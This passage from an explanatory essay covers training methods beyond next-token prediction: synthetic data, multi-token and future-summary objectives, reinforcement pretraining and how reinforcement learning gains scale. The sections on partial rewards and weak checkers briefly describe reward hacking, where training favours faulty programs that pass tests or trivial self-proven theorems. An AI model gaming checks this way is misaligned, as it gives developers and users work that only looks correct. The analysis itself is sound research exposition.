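where I is mutual information, as before. The generated text can't reveal more about the fact than the original text did. A model that wrote a thousand articles about the new alloy from the previous section would have to guess its melting point. Training on the articles would teach the next model the same guess, and perhaps more confidence in it. An outside check, such as a proof checker or an experiment, can separate good guesses from bad ones, and reinforcement learning makes use of such checks.

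The inequality does not account for how hard the information is to extract. Suppose one web page names the engineer who designed a bridge and another gives the year the bridge opened. A generated page could state both facts in one sentence, so a later model would not have to combine them itself. It could also state a rare fact in ten different ways, which makes it harder for a model to memorise the wording without learning the fact. In the terms of Finzi and colleagues, a learner with limited computation can find more structure in the new text even though the total information has not grown.

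Kim and colleagues observed such a gain with a simple setup. They trained a model with 300 million parameters and had it generate text without a prompt. Another model of the same size, trained from scratch on the real text and these samples, reached a lower loss than the first model. Yang and colleagues attribute their own gains to links between documents. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, whereas their generator has to infer what two documents have in common, and the text it generates includes that information.

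In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a model rephrase each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. Training on the results lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text, but the gain had nearly levelled off by 32 versions. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated explanations of how one piece leads to the next raised the figure to 1.80, with less sign of levelling off. The generator, Llama 3.1, had been trained on far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so some of the gain may come from its outside knowledge. The researchers give reasons to think this is not the whole explanation.

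Generated text can also add falsehoods. Yang and colleagues found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in their smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements in well-written articles to do the most damage, because a large model can learn to distinguish random strings from other text but cannot easily recognise these errors.

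New human text can add new facts, but Kim and colleagues cite a growth rate of only 3% a year for web text. For a stock of 300 trillion tokens, that would be about 9 trillion new tokens a year, and models write a growing share of them.

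## Other training objectives on the same text

A developer could keep the training text the same and change what the model is trained to predict from it, instead of repeating, filtering or generating text. This would help if the text already contains what a model needs for a new ability but next-token training fails to extract it.

In principle, next-token prediction leaves nothing out. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities:

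P(w₁ … w_N) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

A model that gets every next-token probability right also gives every text its true probability, including texts that took planning to write. Cao and Vempala point out that, if we ignore how much computation is needed, minimising next-token loss is the same as maximising the probability of whole documents. A new objective can therefore help training get closer to this optimum, or it can change the optimum by rewarding something other than matching the text.

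### A shortcut that prevents planning

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe a simple task on which next-token training ends up far from the optimum. The task uses a graph in which several paths lead out from a central node and never meet. The prompt lists all the edges in random order, then gives the centre and a goal, which is the far end of one path. The model must write the path from the centre to the goal. For example, if the edges are 2→9, 7→4, 7→2 and 4→5, the path from centre 7 to goal 9 is 7, 2, 9. Both 2 and 4 look possible from the centre, but working backwards from the goal is easy because at most one edge leads into each node.

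Next-token training gives the model little reason to work backwards. During training the model sees the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. Once it sees the 2, it only has to find the edge that starts with 2 and copy the other end. The model can use this shortcut to predict every node except the one right after the centre. For that node it has to trace the whole path internally, and it gets no credit for tracing part of it. If each of four steps had ten candidate operations, only one combination in 10,000 would work.

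Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the share of paths that GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, got completely right.

| Graph | Random choice of path | Ordinary training | Earlier answer tokens hidden | Answer written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths, length 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths, length 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
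| 5 paths, length 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths, length 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths, length 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, the model did no better than choosing a path at random, but it failed only at the first step. A small model completed even paths of length 40 almost perfectly when the researchers supplied the correct first node. If they instead supplied a random neighbour of the centre, the models nearly always followed its path outwards, regardless of where it ended.

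A model that guesses between two paths has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on the first node, even though the prompt determines which node is correct. A scaling law fitted to such models would treat this loss as irreducible, as it would for the cellular automaton rule 30. But here the same network can solve the task when trained differently.

One remedy replaces the earlier answer tokens in the model's input with a meaningless placeholder, so that the model can't use the shortcut. With this change, GPT-2 Large solved the easier graphs, and it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it was working backwards. Another remedy, writing the answer from the goal to the centre, worked on every graph. It keeps next-token prediction and changes only the order of the text.

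Neither remedy changes the optimum, because each graph has only one correct answer. On ordinary text, hiding earlier tokens would change it. Suppose a sentence continues with "New York" or "Los Angeles" equally often. A model that can't see its own first word has to choose the second independently, so half the time it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York".

It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that models trained on novels learn to predict a plot's resolution from the preceding events and never learn how the writer planned it, but they did not test this or try very large models. On three-digit addition, hiding the earlier digits of the answer let a small model learn from fewer examples, though writing the answer backwards helped more. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that hiding the answer did not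 work consistently, but counts the result as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

### Predicting further ahead

*Roll the Dice and Look Before You Leap* (Nagarajan and others, 2025) extended the criticism to open-ended tasks. In one task, each sequence lists several "siblings" and then their "parent" (described in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). The siblings are related only through the parent, so the easiest way to write a valid sequence is to choose the parent first. A next-token predictor has to learn which siblings belong together before the parent appears, and this takes more examples.

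Multi-token prediction gives a model some reason to look ahead. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Gloeckle and colleagues added extra output layers, or heads, that predict later tokens from the same context. For τ tokens, the loss is

L_MTP = −Σₜ Σₖ log P(wₜ₊ₖ | w₁ … wₜ), with k from 1 to τ

The term for k = 1 is the ordinary next-token loss. A perfect next-token predictor already contains the information needed to minimize the other terms, because the next-token probabilities determine the probabilities of all later tokens. So with a large enough network, adding those terms doesn't change the main head's optimum.

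Training a model to predict several tokens at once seems to speed up learning more than it raises the level the model can eventually reach. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on code. After 200 billion tokens, predicting four tokens instead of one raised the share of MBPP programming problems solved at the first attempt from 30.0% to 33.8%. After a trillion tokens, the gain was smaller, from 40.7% to 43.1%, and a 1.2-point gain on HumanEval, another programming test, had disappeared. For models trained on ordinary language, predicting two tokens gave no gain on multiple-choice tests, and predicting four slightly lowered scores. Multi-token prediction did improve summaries, but by less when the models had trained on more text.

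Multi-token prediction has since become common. Mahajan and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among the models that use it. It is popular partly because it improves learning and partly because the extra heads can draft several tokens for the main head to check, which speeds up text generation.

*Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that models trained with ordinary next-token prediction already contain a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one. Bachmann and Nagarajan caution that a model's plan may be bad even if we can recover what it is about to write.

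Each extra head looks only one token further, so predicting a distant event would take an impractical number of them. Mahajan and colleagues use a single extra head to predict a summary of the future instead. The simpler version predicts which tokens will appear in a window of later text, regardless of order. The main version first trains a second model to read the same text from right to left, then uses its internal state as the summary:

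L_FSP = L_NTP + Σₜ ‖A(w₁ … wₜ) − R(wₜ₊₂ … w_N)‖²

L_NTP is the ordinary next-token loss, A is the output of the extra head, and R is the reverse model's summary of the text from position t + 2 onwards. Developers discard the extra head after training.

On graphs with two paths of length 8, ordinary training reached 45% accuracy and multi-token prediction 48%, even with four extra heads. Predicting the set of later nodes reached 100%. This simpler summary worked less well in the sibling task when Mahajan and colleagues joined several unrelated families into one sequence, because most later tokens were then unpredictable. With more than six families it no longer sped up learning, whereas the reverse model's summary helped at every number tested. Models trained with each method, including ordinary next-token prediction, eventually wrote valid sequences, so the objective changed only the speed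 of learning on this task.

The team also trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. On the mathematics and programming tests, a model solved a problem if at least one of its 16 attempts was correct.

| Test | Next token | One extra token | Future summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 71.8% | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| ARC-Challenge, harder school science | 53.1% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
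| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 71.6% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| MATH, competition problems | 34.2% | 30.9% | 35.1% |
| MBPP, programming | 65.7% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| HumanEval+, programming | 47.8% | 54.1% | 54.1% |

The future summary beat next-token prediction by 2.7 points on average, although the difference on MATH was within the margin of error. Training the reverse model roughly doubled the compute, and the baseline got no extra compute. Mahajan and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade when compute is growing faster than the supply of text. At 3 billion parameters the results were less clear, and DeepSeek's variant of multi-token prediction did better than the future summary on most tests.

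The gains came despite slightly higher next-token loss. The larger model trained with future summaries had a loss of 1.363 on one held-out collection and 0.937 on another, compared with 1.354 and 0.933 for the ordinary model. Du and colleagues had found that models trained on the same text performed equally well at equal loss, but those models also shared a training objective. Changing the objective can improve abilities without lowering next-token loss.

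The advantage was clearer when text was scarce. Mahajan and colleagues kept total training constant for models with 3 billion parameters, but reduced the unique text from 250 billion tokens read once to 5 billion read 50 times. Ordinary training got worse fastest as the unique text shrank. At about 12.5 billion unique tokens, all the methods that look ahead had a lower next-token loss than ordinary training. These methods probably reduce memorisation, so strong weight decay may provide part of the same gain. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) also describes the benefit of such objectives as sample efficiency, meaning that a model learns more from the same amount of text.

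### Reasoning before predicting ordinary text

Some next tokens, such as the total at the bottom of an invoice, depend on a calculation that the text leaves out. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), by Dong and colleagues, has the model write a chain of thought before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document. The model receives a reward if its prediction matches the actual token, so any text can supply the answers without human labeling.

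Rewarding a model for guessing the next token correctly gives a different optimum from next-token loss. Suppose the next token is "chocolate" 60% of the time and "music" 40%. A model that guesses in those proportions is right 52% of the time, while one that always guesses "chocolate" is right 60% of the time. The reward is therefore highest when the model always picks the most likely token, whereas next-token loss is lowest when it predicts the true probabilities.

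Nvidia's method, which Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) present in *RLP*, instead rewards a thought for how much it improves the prediction:

r(c) = log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, c) − log p̄(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Here c is the thought, p is the probability the model gives the actual next token after generating the thought, and p̄ is the probability a comparison model gives that token without a thought. If the thought raises the probability from 20% to 50%, the reward is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the reward is −0.69. The comparison model is a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions, which makes it harder to earn rewards without predicting better. Training adjusts only which thoughts the model generates and includes no ordinary next-token loss.

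Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward for a thought equals the reduction in cross-entropy compared with a baseline that predicts without one. Cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of the text, and a thought based only on the preceding text adds no information about the next token. RLP therefore does not change the irreducible loss. But it gives the model more computation for each prediction, so a network of a given size can get closer to that limit on tokens that need the extra computation. Standard loss measurements would miss this gain because they don't let the model generate thoughts before predicting.

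The researchers applied RLP to models that had already had ordinary pretraining. They then trained all the models in the same way on worked solutions and, through reinforcement learning, on problems with checked answers. The scores are averages over mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary pretraining | With RLP | Gap | Ordinary, after further training | RLP, after further training | Gap |
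|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 30.9% | 36.0% | 5.2 | 39.9% | 42.5% | 2.6 |
| Nemotron Nano, 12 billion parameters | 42.8% | 61.3% | 18.5 | 65.3% | 68.1% | 2.8 |

In percentage points, the gap between models trained with and without RLP halved for the smaller model after further training and shrank by 85% for the larger one, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the gains compound. On the science tests, averaged over four sampled answers, the larger model scored 64.8% with RLP and 66.9% without it after further training. Later training evidently provides much of what RLP added, even without RLP.

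The larger model had nearly 20 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. After RLP on only 250 million tokens, its score on the knowledge test MMLU rose from 54% to 79%. It could hardly have learned that many facts from so little text, so RLP more likely helped it use facts it had already learned in pretraining.

RLP takes a lot of compute because, in the standard setting, the model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, or up to about 33,000 tokens in all, for a single prediction. The team therefore trained on only one random token per document. Even then, running RLP on 170 million tokens of text took as much compute as ordinary training on 6 billion. At equal compute, RLP still averaged 43.4%, against 38.0% for ordinary training. Limiting thoughts to 64 tokens reduced the compute needed, but the average fell to 11.5%, below the 34% that the starting model scored before RLP on the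 same scale.

In Nvidia's comparison at equal compute, RLP also beat Reinforcement Pre-Training, 42.9% to 35.7%. Hatamizadeh and colleagues add that earlier demonstrations of Reinforcement Pre-Training started from models that had learned to reason from a stronger model, so they don't show whether the method helps an ordinary base model.

Later work mostly predicts longer stretches of text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the next segment of a document instead of the next token. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) first trains a model on documents with thoughts inserted by a teacher model, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's own thoughts. The teacher brings in outside knowledge, so any gain from that stage does not come from the objective alone. The value of reinforcement during pretraining is still unknown for frontier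 models. The largest model in Nvidia's tests had 14 billion parameters, and in April 2026 the survey *The Latent Space* still called the approach a "nascent thread".

### What text with intermediate steps can teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work from 2023, including results by Malach, showing that next-token predictors can efficiently learn any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, if the training text gives the intermediate steps before the answer. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model that can carry out any computation.

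A model trained to tell whether a row of 100 bits contains an odd number of ones has to learn to use all 100 bits if the text gives only the row and the final answer. A rule that leaves out even one bit does no better than chance. If the text also gives the running answer after every bit, each running answer depends on only two earlier tokens, the previous running answer and the latest bit.

The path-finding failure is consistent with this result. The steps that would help the model are in the training text, but they come after the token that depends on them. Writing the path backwards before giving the answer would put them first. A developer can therefore remove this obstacle by changing either the text or the objective.

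The result also doesn't show that ordinary web text is enough, because such text often leaves out the steps. A next-token predictor then has to reconstruct them within a single prediction, and the theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

The order of prediction can make a task harder. If a document states the product of two primes before its factors, a model has to factor the product to predict what comes next. Cao and Vempala note that a program can easily write such documents by choosing the primes first. With an objective that allowed it to do the same, a model could match these documents with far less computation. But this would not help when a user supplies the number, because the model would still have to find the factors.

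## How reinforcement learning trains on new text, and how its gains scale

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the intermediate steps that web pages often leave out. A program checks the final answer, and training makes the chains of thought that led to correct answers more likely. Because the model produces the training text and the checker sets the training goal, reinforcement learning changes both the distribution and the objective used in pretraining.

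### One training step

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training step, in which the model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems, 768 in all. A checker gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.25.

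The parameters then move in the direction

∇J = average over attempts of [ a · Σₜ ∇ log p(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁) ]

where J is the expected reward, x the problem, w₁, w₂ and so on the tokens of the attempt, and a its advantage. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Researchers call this formula the policy gradient. It makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, including any wrong turns that the model later corrected, and every token of a failed attempt less likely.

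RL trains on text the model itself generates, and gives each text a weight, a, based on its success. If a were always 1 and the text came from an archive, this would be ordinary next-token training. Each update changes the model, so its next attempts come from a slightly different distribution.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows the shift exactly for a simple version of RL that trains only on the model's successful attempts. The task is again to tell whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. Some of the original training texts work through the row bit by bit, and the rest give only an answer. After pretraining, the model imitates both kinds, but it can only guess when it skips the steps. The paper proves that the first round of RL is the same as next-token prediction on a mixture with a larger share of step-by-step texts.

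Suppose the model writes out the steps in 10% of its attempts and always gets those right, while its short answers are right half the time. The attempts with written steps then make up 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or 18%, of the successful ones. If every later round works the same way, their share rises to 31% after two rounds and 99% after ten. The model ends up using a method that was rare in its original text.

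The rewards in RL add information because they depend on correct answers that the model has not seen. The model's attempts alone add no information about the world, for the same reason that synthetic text adds none. If the problems and the checker stay the same throughout training, RL can also saturate.

### A penalty for leaving the base model

Some developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Training then maximises

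E[r] − b · D_KL(p ‖ p₀)

where r is the reward, p₀ the probabilities before RL, p the new ones, and b the strength of the penalty. At the best p, the quantity r − b · ln(p/p₀) is the same for every answer that the starting model can give. Otherwise, moving a little probability from one answer to another would raise the total. Solving for p gives

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where y is an answer and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With b = 0.2, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e^5, or about 148. A correct answer that starts at 1% gets a weight of 1.48 against 0.99 for all the wrong answers together, so its probability rises to 60%.

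| Probability of the correct answer before RL | After RL, b = 0.2 | After RL, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 0.0001% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer with probability zero stays at zero, however weak the penalty. Real language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, but an answer can be so rare that training never samples it. Training may then fall short of the formula, which describes the best possible result. For example, with b = 0.04, the formula would raise an answer's probability from one in a billion to 99%, but a run with a few million attempts would almost certainly never produce that answer, so the answer would never be rewarded.

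Under the formula, correct answers also keep their relative probabilities. If one correct method starts at 0.9% and another at 0.1%, they end at 54% and 6%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model that first chooses a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the unsuccessful strategies disappear on the training problems and the successful ones keep their relative probabilities. With no penalty, only the successful strategies that were most likely at the start remain.

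The table is an idealisation because many large training runs, including those of Khatri and colleagues, omit the penalty. It also treats each problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one can make a rare answer to another more likely. Whether this creates new abilities or only brings out existing ones is a separate dispute.

### Capability gained at the same pretraining loss

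At roughly the same pretraining loss, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI (149 against 127, by Lorica's figures). When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, o3 could complete tasks about 20 times as long as GPT-4o could.

Over a longer period, OpenAI's models gained about 26 points in under three years. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 126, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-5.2 at 152. OpenAI's published losses differ little between the two base models, so this gain came with hardly any improvement in prediction.

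The gains came partly from RL and partly from the later models writing far more before they answer. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet model on which it was probably based. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model did only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times longer. RL had made the longer chains useful, but they require extra computation for every question.

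Ivanov's regression of November 2026 separates better prediction from other progress in 19 open-weight reasoning models. They have 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. The regression predicts a model's ECI score from two numbers, its base model's loss and its release date:

ECI = c₀ + c₁ · loss + c₂ · date

Ivanov estimates c₂, the yearly gain in score at a fixed loss, at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). The two variables together explain 90% of the variation in scores.

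The 52% includes more than the effect of RL, because release date stands for everything that improved over those 18 months, including distillation from stronger models, longer chains of thought, and changes in pretraining that help on benchmarks without lowering the average loss. But every model in the sample already reasons before answering, so the estimate leaves out the initial jump from ordinary to reasoning models, which was the larger part of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

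Ivanov excluded DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the available machine. Using only one company's models could change the result considerably, but 52% stayed within the margin of error in every variation. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on loss made their developers rely on later training alone.

Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Whether they are depends on how far the gains from RL continue and how much those gains depend on the base model.

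### S-shaped curves and their ceilings

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on measuring how RL improves with compute. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The average share of correct attempts, or pass rate, followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

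C is the RL compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is 30% (an invented figure), A is 61% and B is 2. The pass rate is then 45.5% at C_mid, 55% at twice that compute and 60.7% at ten times. A further thousandfold increase would add only 0.3 points.

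In the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the model's pass rate stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000. Repeated runs of the final method, ScaleRL, gave ceilings within about 2 points of one another.

But the 61% ceiling is specific to one model, method and set of problems. In a less refined version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Precision matters because the programs that generate attempts and those that update parameters calculate token probabilities slightly differently, and RL is very sensitive to these differences. Longer attempts and larger batches also raised the ceiling, although they slowed early progress. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of its RL compute. Other changes, such as reducing the time chips spend idle, mostly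 helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner.

The pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it must have some ceiling, but that ceiling is hard to estimate before a run gets close to it, much like the irreducible loss in pretraining. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to two runs, and both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation on average. They then continued training to nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. They also prove that their simplified model of strategy choice approximates both formulas over a short enough range. Meta reported straight-line gains for Muse Spark too, but these were in scores during training.

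The base model affects both how well a model performs at the start of RL and how fast it improves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues studied this in chess, where they could control all the training data. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them on puzzles with RL. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

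Lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after a given amount of RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly constant number of points over the range tested. Models pretrained on more games started RL with higher scores and gained more points from each tenfold increase. The same pattern held for a language model with a billion parameters trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

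The best share of compute to spend on RL still grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for models with 20 million parameters. These models and budgets are tiny, and answers to chess puzzles can be checked perfectly, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models. But the experiment is evidence against treating RL as a replacement for pretraining. If the same pattern holds at larger scale, a small fall in loss that adds little to a base model's own scores may add more after RL.

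### How much compute a gain takes

Gains that follow a straight line in the logarithm of compute never level off, but they may come to require too much compute. Ord estimated how much RL requires from charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, letting o1 use 100 times as much compute per answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much compute. This is consistent with the chart for o3, where a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the models' scores from about 26% to 88%.

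Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggested that 1,000 times more compute per answer improves a model about as much as 100 times more pretraining, roughly the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For the same gain, RL compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as compute per answer, so matching that improvement would take about a million times more RL.

The first increases in RL added little to total training compute because RL started so small. If RL takes 1% of the compute used for pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, or by 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal RL and pretraining compute in July 2025. Ord thought that the other leading companies were close to this level in November 2025, and that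 they might get one or two more jumps in reasoning before scaling RL further required large increases in total compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there are too few data to put much confidence in the factor of 10,000. OpenAI's charts contain few points, and the original version omitted the compute figures. Performance can also be made to rise faster with compute. On Khatri and colleagues' charts, ScaleRL's pass rate rises more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, an older and widely used method, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3. If the slope doubled on OpenAI's chart too, the same gain would take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000. Epoch AI expects that better algorithms and more varied tasks have already brought large improvements.

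The reply is that RL does work largely by making longer answers useful, but that the cost of those answers probably won't last. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to reach the same accuracy. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell to roughly a third in eight months.

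Capability scores have kept rising since Ord's forecast. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, at 162, ten points above GPT-5.2. The increase doesn't refute the forecast, because OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall quickly by then. A better test would compare models trained from the same base model with increasing amounts of RL, all using the same number of tokens to answer.

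### Little information in each reward

Ord explains the high cost partly by how little a model can learn from one attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he points out that a reward of 0 or 1 contains at most one bit of information. It contains less when the result is predictable. If p is the chance of success, the average information in bits is

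H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information per attempt at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. A chain of thought may take 10,000 tokens, and an attempt at a long software task perhaps a million. Ord estimates that for most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits, or 30,000 bits over 10,000 tokens.

These are limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns that actual learning may be very different. Much of the information in pretraining concerns details like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website, whereas a reward always carries information about the task. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run raised the model's scores across mathematics tests with little reward information. It had 200 steps of 512 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt earned either 0 or 1, all the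 rewards together contained at most 1.6 million bits, or about 0.2 megabytes.

Partial rewards provide more information than a single pass or fail. If a program has to pass ten tests, the checker can give 0.3 for passing three. Training can then reward a nearly correct program more than a useless one, even on a problem that the model never solves completely. But partial rewards change the goal, so a model may learn to pass the three easy tests in a way that can never pass the other seven.

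The steps in a chain of thought are harder to score. *RAPID* (2025) rewards only the final result, citing evidence from DeepSeek that it is difficult to tell whether an unfinished solution is on the right track.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) tries to make such judgments more accurate. It trains a model to estimate the chance of success from any point in an attempt, and shows this model other attempts at the same problem along with their rewards. If the estimate drops from 40% to 10% after a certain step, that step probably contains a mistake, so training can discourage that step instead of the whole attempt. Seeing the other attempts made the estimates much more accurate. The method makes better use of the available rewards, but it receives no new information about the correct answer.

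Hatamizadeh and colleagues' RLP avoids the shortage by taking its rewards from ordinary text, but the goal is again to predict that text.

### Problems that are too hard or too easy

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, their rewards equal the average and every advantage is zero. The policy gradient is therefore zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 15%. At 0.1%, it is 1.6%. More attempts help, but at a success rate of one in a million, the model would need about a million attempts to get one success on average.

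The same thing happens when all the attempts succeed. Khatri and colleagues leave both kinds of problem out of the update, and they permanently drop any problem the model has solved at least 90% of the time. As the model improves, it can learn from fewer of the remaining problems. A developer has to keep adding harder problems that the model sometimes solves, and RL on easier problems can help the model start solving harder ones.

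Self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically. When a chess program plays against a copy of itself, its opponent improves at the same rate, so the result stays uncertain and each game remains informative. AlphaZero used self-play to surpass its predecessors without learning from any human games. Shen and colleagues consider the same approach impractical for language models that start from nothing, because there are too many possible texts and a random one almost never earns a reward. After pretraining, some of the model's attempts succeed.

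Outside games, a model can write new problems for itself, but something still has to check the solutions. A proof checker can do this for any theorem stated in its formal language. It doesn't measure how interesting the theorem is, so a model rewarded for proving its own theorems might keep producing trivial ones.

### Too few kinds of task

Khatri and colleagues increased RL compute by training on the same problems several times, which resembles repeating text in pretraining. Adding more problems of the same kind would let performance on such problems keep improving for longer, but it might do little for other abilities.

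Cheng and colleagues tested this by training two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and code, one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not its performance on every task. In their theory, the results are uneven because a strategy that works on all the training problems becomes more common on other tasks too, even those where it fails.

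Ord also expects RL to produce deep but narrow abilities, because it gives a model so little information per unit of compute. DeepMind's Go program was far better than any human at Go but could not play noughts and crosses. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that developers had not thought about, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised them. RL, by contrast, mainly improves the abilities developers choose to train. If Ord is right, progress depends on how many kinds of task developers can build, and benchmarks that resemble those tasks will overstate overall progress.

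### Weak checkers

A checker that accepts wrong answers can impose a ceiling even when the model knows a correct one. Suppose that a model writes a correct program 1% of the time and a faulty program that passes all the tests 5% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, so RL makes both more likely by the same factor:

| | Before RL | After RL, b = 0.2 | After RL, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1% | 15% | 16.7% |
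| Faulty program that passes | 5% | 75% | 83.3% |
| Program that fails the tests | 94% | 10% | 0.1% |

The measured pass rate rises from 6% to nearly 100%, but the share of correct programs can never exceed one in six, even with more RL compute. A test that catches the faulty programs would remove this limit without any change to the model or the training method.

Checkers are fairly reliable for mathematics with known answers and for well-tested software. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration in capability scores may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. A business plan or a new scientific theory may take months to prove right or wrong, and each attempt then yields only one reward, which may be misleading. A second model can judge such work sooner, but RL will then favour any work that this model wrongly scores highly. Developers are already trying to extend RL beyond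 easily checked tasks to longer ones, which Pachocki discusses in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

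## Whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities or brings out existing ones

If RL only makes a model choose more reliably among answers it could already give, the base model limits what RL can achieve. RL could delay the effects of saturation in pretraining but not prevent them. If RL can instead build abilities the base model lacked, capabilities could keep growing even if base models stopped improving. Researchers disagree about this, partly because it is hard to distinguish an ability a model lacks from one it rarely shows.

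### Counting the problems a model can solve

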